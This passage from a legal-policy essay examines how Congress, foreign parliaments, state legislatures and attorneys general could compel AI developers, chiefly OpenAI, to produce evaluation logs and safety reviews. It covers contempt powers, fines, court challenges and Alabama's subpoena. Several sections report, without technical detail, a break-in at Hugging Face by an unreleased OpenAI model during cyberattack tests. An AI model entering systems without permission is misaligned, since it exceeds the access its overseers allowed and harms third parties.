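The historical record also offers little support for a power to fine. Point of Order's *Colonel Anderson's Contempt* (2019) found that nobody directly asserted such a power in the long House debate over Anderson, although one opponent accused the other side of wanting to "fine and imprison at discretion." Robert Randall, who tried to bribe members in 1795, and Samuel Houston, who assaulted one in 1832, each had to pay fees before the House released them, but these seem to have been the costs of custody. The Congressional Research Service looked for a case in which Congress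 had fined someone for contempt and found none.

### A chance to be heard

A chamber would also have to give the person a hearing before it imposed a fine. The rule arose from a protest in Wisconsin on 29 September 1969, when James Groppi, a Catholic priest, led demonstrators into the State Assembly to oppose welfare cuts. They occupied the chamber from midday until close to midnight. Two days later the Assembly voted to jail him for six months or until its session ended, whichever came first. Groppi was already in the county jail on a related charge, but nobody told him about the vote beforehand or asked for his side.

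In *Groppi v. Leslie* (1972), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the punishment. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that legislatures can punish contempt without a full criminal trial, which could paralyze their work. But the accused must have notice and some opportunity to respond. He might show that the legislature had the wrong man, or give an explanation that reduced the penalty. Burger left the length and form of the hearing largely to legislatures.

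Groppi faced jail, but Burger relied on cases that also require notice and a hearing before the government takes property. If the House wants to fine OpenAI, it should therefore tell the company the charge and the proposed amount, and let its lawyers answer before the vote. A one-day hearing before a committee would probably be enough. A company facing a fine of millions of dollars might argue that it needs more than that, and *Groppi* doesn't settle the question.

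### Garland, Bondi and the Clintons

The House came close to testing these questions in July 2024. A month earlier it had held Garland in contempt for withholding recordings of President Biden's interview with a special counsel, and the Justice Department had declined to prosecute. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, first wanted the House to arrest Garland but then changed her resolution to fine him instead, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

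The resolution, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), would have found Garland in contempt and ordered the Speaker to fine him $10,000 a day until he handed over the recordings. Garland could not have used appropriated funds to pay. After 25 days, he would have owed more than his annual salary. The resolution did not provide for a hearing before the fine began or include a way to collect it.

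The resolution to hold the Attorney General in inherent contempt failed on 11 July by 204 votes to 210. Four Republicans voted against it, and it would have passed by 208 to 206 if they had voted for it. One of them, Tom McClintock of California, agreed in *HRes 1344 Invoking Inherent Contempt Against Attorney General* that the Justice Department had applied a double standard by jailing two Trump advisers for the same offense. But he thought the lawsuit the House had already filed for the recordings was "the appropriate response."

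In 2020, Democrats led by Ted Lieu of California also proposed a House rule allowing fines of up to $25,000, rising to $100,000 for continued defiance. The *Congressional Inherent Contempt Resolution of 2023* revived the idea, but the House did not adopt it.

In December 2025, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, and Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, began drafting an inherent contempt measure to fine Attorney General Pam Bondi (Ma, 2025, *‘Inherent contempt’ charges are being drafted now to fine AG Pam Bondi*). They wanted her to release the government's full files on Jeffrey Epstein, as required by a new law they had sponsored. The Washington Examiner reported that Khanna described a fine of up to $5,000 a day after a 30-day grace period. There is no public sign that the House voted on the plan.

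Luna tried again on 22 January 2026, the day after the Oversight Committee voted to recommend contempt for Bill and Hillary Clinton. Her resolution (House of Representatives, 2026) would have fined them $5,000 a day. It went to the Rules Committee. The proposed fine probably had little influence on the Clintons' decision to testify, since they also faced a floor vote on a criminal referral.

Luna's second resolution is more relevant to AI developers than the other attempts because it targeted the Clintons, who were private citizens. If Congress tries to fine the attorney general, the executive branch may claim executive privilege and can refuse to help collect the fine. Fining a private person or a company avoids the privilege claim, but the executive branch could still refuse to help collect.

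### Holding a company in contempt

The House can't jail a corporation, so it would have to decide which person to arrest. The easiest choice is whoever received the subpoena. If the committee addressed the subpoena only to OpenAI, the House would have to look, as prosecutors would, for the executive who kept the company from obeying. In 1934 the Senate tried the president of one airline and a vice president of another over papers in their lawyer's files, and convicted only the one who had destroyed some of them.

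Detention would not itself produce any records. Black's committee could have Jurney remove five filing cabinets from MacCracken's office and put them under guard, and the Supreme Court did not rule on whether that was lawful. But OpenAI's logs are on servers that a sergeant at arms couldn't search without the company's help. The board could leave Altman in custody until the session ended rather than release an internal safety review, although few boards would want to.

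The House could fine the company directly, but the amounts proposed so far are small for a large developer. In 2025 OpenAI took in $10,000 roughly every 24 seconds. A fine of $10,000 a day would take 20 days to match the usual maximum criminal fine for a company. The House could choose a much larger sum, since no statute caps it. The company would then argue that the fine violated the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines and the *Anderson* rule that Congress must use the least power needed.

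Collection is a bigger obstacle. The House collects fines from its own members by deducting them from their pay, which it can't do with OpenAI. The Treasury can subtract debts from what the government owes a contractor, but it answers to President Trump and could refuse to treat the fine as a valid debt. The House could sue for the money, but OpenAI would argue that no law gives the House the right to sue. The House could also threaten to arrest an executive if the company didn't pay, but that would bring back the problems the fine was supposed to avoid.

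The penalty would also affect how a court got involved. A detained executive could ask for a writ of habeas corpus right away. The judge would consider whether the committee had authority and a legislative purpose, and whether the House had given the executive a fair chance to respond. The judge might also consider whether the records were pertinent. Under *Jurney*, the judge would not decide whether the executive had disobeyed.

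A fined company such as OpenAI couldn't use habeas corpus, because nobody would be in custody. The Speech or Debate Clause would probably block a suit against the members who voted for the fine. The company could wait until someone tried to collect the fine and then sue that person, much as Anderson and Kilbourn sued the officers who had held them. If the House had to sue to collect, the judge would probably examine the subpoena as closely as in any other enforcement suit.

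### Free of prosecutors, but not of judges

Interest in inherent contempt has grown since the November election, because Democrats expect Trump's Justice Department to ignore their referrals. *Congress Must Assert Enforceable Powers to Check a Rogue Executive* (Craig, 2026) lists it among the tools that the new majorities could use without the department. Hartmann's *Congress has a weapon against Trump he may have forgotten about* calls for Congress to lock up people who defy subpoenas. Both are mainly about administration officials, but their reasoning also applies to an AI developer that the administration favors. A House majority could act against the developer's executives without a prosecutor, a Senate vote or the president's signature.

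A pardon might not help the executive either. In 1925 the Supreme Court held that a president can pardon someone punished for contempt of court, but indicated that a pardon can't stop a penalty meant to compel obedience. If the same distinction applies to contempt of Congress, Trump could not use a pardon to free an executive whom the House was holding to make him produce the logs.

Dave Aronberg, a former Florida prosecutor, warned in *Don't Count on "Inherent Contempt"* that the plan to fine Bondi wouldn't be easy. Some of the usual objections are weaker for a private executive, who has no federal bodyguards to resist an arrest and no claim to executive privilege. But the political risk remains, because members would be voting to jail a well-known businessman on their own judgment, and he could present himself as the victim of a partisan trial.

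Court challenges are a more serious difficulty. MacCracken lost his, but he was free on bond for almost a year between his sentence and the Supreme Court's ruling. Mally Daugherty's case took nearly three years. If a judge released Altman on bail while he appealed, the House's session could end before the courts finished, and the House could no longer hold him. It could presumably order a new arrest in the next session, but he could challenge that one too.

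The House would have its best chance if it used its contempt power to get testimony. Officers can bring a reluctant witness to a hearing within days, and a judge is more likely to allow a few hours in custody than open-ended detention. A committee could question Altman under oath about what the logs contain and who decided to withhold them, though he could still invoke the Fifth Amendment.

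## What parliaments, state legislatures and attorneys general can compel

Other public bodies want some of the same evidence from AI developers as Congress does. On 20 August 2026 Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for its records of the Hugging Face break-in, which no congressional committee is known to have done. Two days after the deadline, OpenAI had not supplied everything. Foreign parliaments can do little to an executive who stays out of the country. California's legislature has power over most of the large American developers because they are based there, but it seems never to have held a technology company in contempt.

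### How the British Parliament got Facebook's emails

In 2018 a British House of Commons committee was investigating how Facebook handled users' data, and Mark Zuckerberg had repeatedly declined to testify. Six4Three, a small American app company, had obtained internal Facebook emails through a lawsuit in California. Its founder, Ted Kramer, came to London on business that November.

The committee ordered Kramer to hand over the documents on 19 November and reported two days later that he had not complied, according to the UK Parliament's inquiry record, *Disinformation and 'fake news'*. The House's serjeant at arms went to Kramer's hotel and gave him a final warning and two hours to comply, The Herald reported. Kramer still refused. The serjeant escorted him to Parliament, where he was told he could face fines and imprisonment, according to Fortune (2018). He then gave up the documents.

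Facebook protested that a California court had sealed the emails. The committee published a selection anyway on 5 December, 16 days after its order. British law protects Parliament's publications from lawsuits, and a foreign court's seal doesn't bind Parliament. In its final report, also called *Disinformation and 'fake news'*, the committee discussed what the emails showed about how Facebook valued data about users' friends and targeted competing apps. Kramer still had to answer to the California judge, who ordered him to surrender his laptop for inspection.

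The Columbia Journalism Review called the committee's jurisdiction over a visiting American questionable, but Kramer gave in, so the committee never had to prove it. The House of Commons can reprimand or jail an outsider, but it has jailed none since 1880 and last fined anyone in 1666. Dominic Cummings, who had directed the main campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, refused to testify in the same inquiry, and the House only admonished him in 2019. In 2022 its privileges committee proposed making it a crime to ignore a summons, which suggests that members doubted the old powers would work.

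The committee got Facebook's emails from another company, and a British committee could try to get an AI developer's evaluation logs the same way. Apollo Research, which examines OpenAI's models, has staff in London. An evaluator or employee who visited Britain with access to the files would be in much the same position as Kramer. Google DeepMind's London executives are already in Britain, so they could not avoid a summons by staying out of the country.

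### Canada's summons to Zuckerberg

In 2019 the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons summoned Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, to a hearing in Ottawa on 28 May. Neither came, and Facebook sent two policy officials, Kevin Chan and Neil Potts, instead. The committee then voted for an open-ended summons, which officials could serve on either executive if they entered Canada. Members also discussed contempt, but only the full House can punish it, and the House never voted. Parliament dissolved that September for an election, which ended the committee's work.

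Canada's House of Commons can reprimand people or jail them until its session ends, but it last jailed someone in 1913, and its power to impose fines is doubtful. It can still embarrass people who live in Canada. In April 2024 it made Kristian Firth stand at the bar of the chamber, where the Speaker admonished him and members questioned him. Firth was a partner in GC Strategies, a technology staffing firm that had worked on a government travel app, and he had refused to answer a committee's questions about the contract.

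The House could not do that to Zuckerberg, because a summons from Ottawa or London has no legal force in California. American law lets foreign courts and tribunals ask a federal judge to collect evidence for them, but a committee considering new laws probably doesn't count as a tribunal. Extradition wouldn't help either, because treaties generally cover serious crimes, and neither Britain nor Canada has made ignoring a summons a serious crime.

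A parliament can summon the company's local staff instead. In 2023 another Canadian committee summoned several Google executives after the company blocked news for some users as a test. Sabrina Geremia, the head of Google's Canadian business, testified, but Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, did not. Local managers, however, are unlikely to know why engineers in San Francisco kept a test running.

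### Invitations to AI developers

British committees have mostly relied on invitations. In 2025 Google and OpenAI declined to attend a joint session on AI and copyright held by two Commons committees, citing a government consultation on the subject. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, sent them four questions and asked them to attend any future public session, Screen Daily reported.

In January 2026 X, the social network xAI had bought the year before, declined to send a witness to an inquiry into disinformation. Its representative wrote that the company looked forward to supporting the committee's "ongoing work in the future," according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence with the Government Affairs Department at X* (2026). Senior managers from Meta and Microsoft did answer questions on 25 February, at a hearing listed in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and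 the Regulation of AI* (2026).

There is no public sign that a British committee followed any refusal with a formal summons. After the Hugging Face break-in, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the government's AI minister asking for an update (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's request to meet Britain's AI Security Institute went unconfirmed for almost two months, according to the committee's *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026).

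### State legislatures

American state legislatures have powers much like those of Congress. In California, refusing a legislative subpoena without a lawful excuse is a misdemeanor, which usually carries up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. Either house can also jail the person by its own vote.

In New York, a person who refuses to comply with a legislative subpoena faces up to 364 days in jail, while a company usually faces a fine of up to $5,000. Either house can also jail a witness until its session ends, and a committee can ask a state judge to order compliance. Unlike Congress, New York lets a company challenge a subpoena without first risking a contempt charge. The company can ask the committee to withdraw or narrow the subpoena and, if that fails, ask a judge to quash it.

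Neither legislature is publicly known to have held a technology company in contempt. California lawmakers did investigate Oracle in 2002 over a $95 million software contract it had won without competitive bidding. Oracle's representatives testified and the state canceled the contract, so the lawmakers had little need to test their contempt power.

California is much better placed than New York to pursue AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, so a legislative committee in Sacramento could serve subpoenas on their executives in the state. A New York committee could serve a developer's Manhattan office, but the company would probably object that its logs and engineers were in California. The law that most states use to enforce each other's subpoenas covers only those issued by courts, not legislatures. The committee would do better to seek an order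 from a New York judge, who could fine a company that does business in the state but probably couldn't make an engineer travel from San Francisco to testify.

### What Alabama demanded

On 3 August 2026 the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Sam Altman about the Hugging Face break-in. They told OpenAI to stop tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced cyberattacks until it could show that it had them under control. They also told it not to punish whistleblowers, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Alabama, one of the 15 states, followed the letter with a subpoena 17 days later.

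Alabama relied on its consumer protection law, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act. *Discovery of Information* (2026), a section of the Alabama Code, lets the attorney general subpoena "any person" for relevant papers, documents and physical evidence when investigating a possible violation, without a judge's approval or a vote. Katherine Robertson, chief counsel to Attorney General Steve Marshall, signed the subpoena, and a colleague sent it by certified mail to OpenAI's general counsel in San Francisco.

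The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) makes 16 requests. They cover all documents about a break-in by an OpenAI model, the tests that led to it, and any other case in which an OpenAI model entered a computer system without permission. The subpoena also requests all documents about OpenAI's rules for testing models safely, including complaints that it lacked such rules. These requests plainly include evaluation logs and internal safety reviews.

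None of the requests mentions training data, but one covers "all materials" about the unreleased model that took part in the attack. Robertson defined a document as nearly any record in any form, so that request, read literally, could include the model's training data and even its weights. A judge might well narrow it, since neither would reveal much about what happened during the test.

Robertson also asked for things that Congress probably can't get with a subpoena for documents. She told OpenAI to describe its safety measures in detail and to name every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of any model test. OpenAI could object that the Act mentions producing papers and evidence but not writing new answers. The request for names could also discourage employees from raising concerns, although the states' letter had asked OpenAI to protect them.

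OpenAI had until 10 a.m. on 14 September to respond. It had to list any document it withheld as privileged and supply an affidavit swearing that it had withheld nothing else. The affidavit had no exception for trade secrets, so OpenAI could not sign it if it had withheld test questions or source code only because they were trade secrets.

On 16 September Robertson told CBS News that her office had been in contact with OpenAI but "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). She wanted to know what had gone wrong before deciding on further legal action. OpenAI had said in August that it would give government authorities a technical report once it finished its own review. There is no public sign that Alabama has since asked a court to enforce the subpoena or that OpenAI has supplied the remaining material.

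### Going to court over the Alabama subpoena

If OpenAI has no "lawful excuse" for refusing, the attorney general can ask a court to order it to comply. The section sets no penalty for the refusal itself, so OpenAI would risk punishment only if it disobeyed the court's order. Alabama law limits the punishment for contempt of a circuit court to five days in jail and a $100 fine, but a judge can also impose fines or jail to force compliance.

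OpenAI's best objection may be that Alabama is investigating something with little connection to Alabama. The Next Web noted that none of the 16 requests mentions the state's residents or conduct aimed at them. OpenAI ran its tests elsewhere, and Hugging Face is not an Alabama company. Robertson could answer that OpenAI sells ChatGPT in Alabama and that the logs would help show whether it had misled customers there about safety. That argument would be reasonable for the break-in logs but weaker for the request for every safety complaint an employee has ever made. OpenAI might also argue that an Alabama judge has no authority over a California company in such a dispute.

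Trade secrets probably would not defeat the subpoena. The Supreme Court of Alabama's *Ex Parte General Motors Acceptance Corp* (1994) arose from a subpoena under the same section for the credit criteria and software of GMAC, a car lender. GMAC had spent several million dollars developing its programs and feared that competitors would learn how they worked. A judge first barred the attorney general from showing confidential files to experts who worked for General Motors dealers, competitors or any financial services company. Less than three weeks later, he relaxed the order to allow financial analysts whose companies did not compete directly in car loans.

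GMAC asked the Alabama Supreme Court to restore the stricter order. The attorney general replied that only people who had worked for General Motors or GMAC, or certain financial analysts, could understand the material. The court accepted that GMAC owned the information but upheld the looser order as adequate protection. A dispute over evaluation logs would raise the same problem, because many of the people who could interpret them work for OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI could ask the judge to approve each expert by name.

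OpenAI could also go to court first, although the Act doesn't provide a procedure for it. The Alabama Code's *Enforcement procedures* (2009), part of the state's telemarketing law, does let the recipient of a subpoena petition a court to change it or set it aside. Robertson could argue that the legislature deliberately left such a procedure out of the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, but that wouldn't necessarily stop a judge from hearing OpenAI's request for protection.

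Suing in federal court is a less certain option. Twitter sued the Texas attorney general in 2021 over a demand for its content moderation records. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, dismissed the suit in 2022 because Twitter could ignore the demand without penalty until a judge enforced it.

In April 2026 the US Supreme Court took a different view in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded donors' names from a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women. The Court unanimously let the nonprofit sue in federal court before any judge had enforced the demand, because fear of exposure could already deter donors. Sidley's *Supreme Court’s First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options* calls the ruling narrow because it rested on a First Amendment injury and a civil rights statute that lets people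 sue state officials.

OpenAI's dispute with Alabama does not involve donors' names. The company could argue that naming employees who raised concerns would discourage others from speaking up, but it would have to show that this harmed its own rights. OpenAI would also find it harder to show that it had already suffered an injury, because Alabama's demand, unlike New Jersey's, contains no warning of contempt or other penalties. A claim that the state was demanding trade secrets would resemble the nonprofit's case even less.

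### Other investigations by attorneys general

Like Alabama, New York has subpoenaed OpenAI. Its attorney general served the subpoena on 12 June 2026, seeking documents on advertising, the handling of health data, minors, deep learning models and internal policies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) reports that a coalition of 42 attorneys general is investigating the company and that the subpoena arrived days after OpenAI filed to sell shares to the public. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would respond "constructively" (*OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026).

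Unlike Congress, attorneys general can use the records to sue the company for breaking the law. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. Once a state has sued, it can demand documents through ordinary discovery, and a judge can punish a company that withholds them, in some cases by treating disputed facts as proved.

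Florida has also opened a criminal investigation connected with a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, lists demands for staff lists and organizational charts for three dates. Investigators could use these records to decide whom to question.

### Compared with Congress

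| Body | Speed | Sanction for refusing | Confidentiality | Can the company challenge it first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Slow if the company resists; Backpage made its main production 434 days after the first subpoena | Up to 12 months in jail and a fine, if prosecutors act; contempt of court after a judge's order | Up to the committee; members are immune for disclosures in legislative work | Rarely |
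| Alabama attorney general | One office can issue the subpoena and go to court; OpenAI had 25 days to answer | None at first; contempt of court after a judge's order | By agreement or a judge's protective order | Probably in state court; in federal court only for some constitutional claims |
| British House of Commons | 16 days from order to publication in the Six4Three case | Reprimand or jail, but no outsider jailed since 1880 | Up to the committee | No |
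| Canadian House of Commons | Zuckerberg never appeared | Reprimand or jail, but nobody jailed since 1913 | Up to the committee | Generally no |
| California legislature | No known contempt case against a technology company | Usually up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine; jail by vote of either house | Mostly up to the committee | Unclear |
| New York legislature | No known contempt case against a technology company | Up to 364 days in jail, or usually a fine of up to $5,000 for a company; jail by vote of either house | Mostly up to the committee | Yes, after asking the committee to withdraw or change the subpoena |

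Robertson told CBS that state attorneys general have tools "a lot more agile" than Congress's policymaking. They can at least start an investigation more quickly. Alabama issued its subpoena 30 days after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the attack, while the House members who wanted the same logs could only write letters.

The advantage shrinks once a company goes to court. New Jersey issued its demand to the nonprofit in 2023, and they were still fighting over it in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Pregnancy Center Renews Subpoena Fight Post SCOTUS Ruling* (2026). OpenAI also risks less by initially refusing Alabama than by refusing Congress. An executive who defies Congress may already have committed a crime, but under the Alabama section she could wait for a judge to rule and then obey.

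A company's secrets are safer with Alabama's attorney general than with Congress. A judge who issued a protective order could punish the attorney general's office for violating it, but could not punish a member of Congress for revealing the secrets at a hearing. OpenAI might therefore give the attorney general records that it would fight to keep from a House committee.

The committee could then ask Alabama for copies, which a state official could share voluntarily unless an agreement or court order prevented it. A House committee investigating OpenAI might find a Republican attorney general willing to help. OpenAI's lawyers would want any confidentiality agreement with Alabama to specify whether the state may send the records to Congress, and to require notice before it does.
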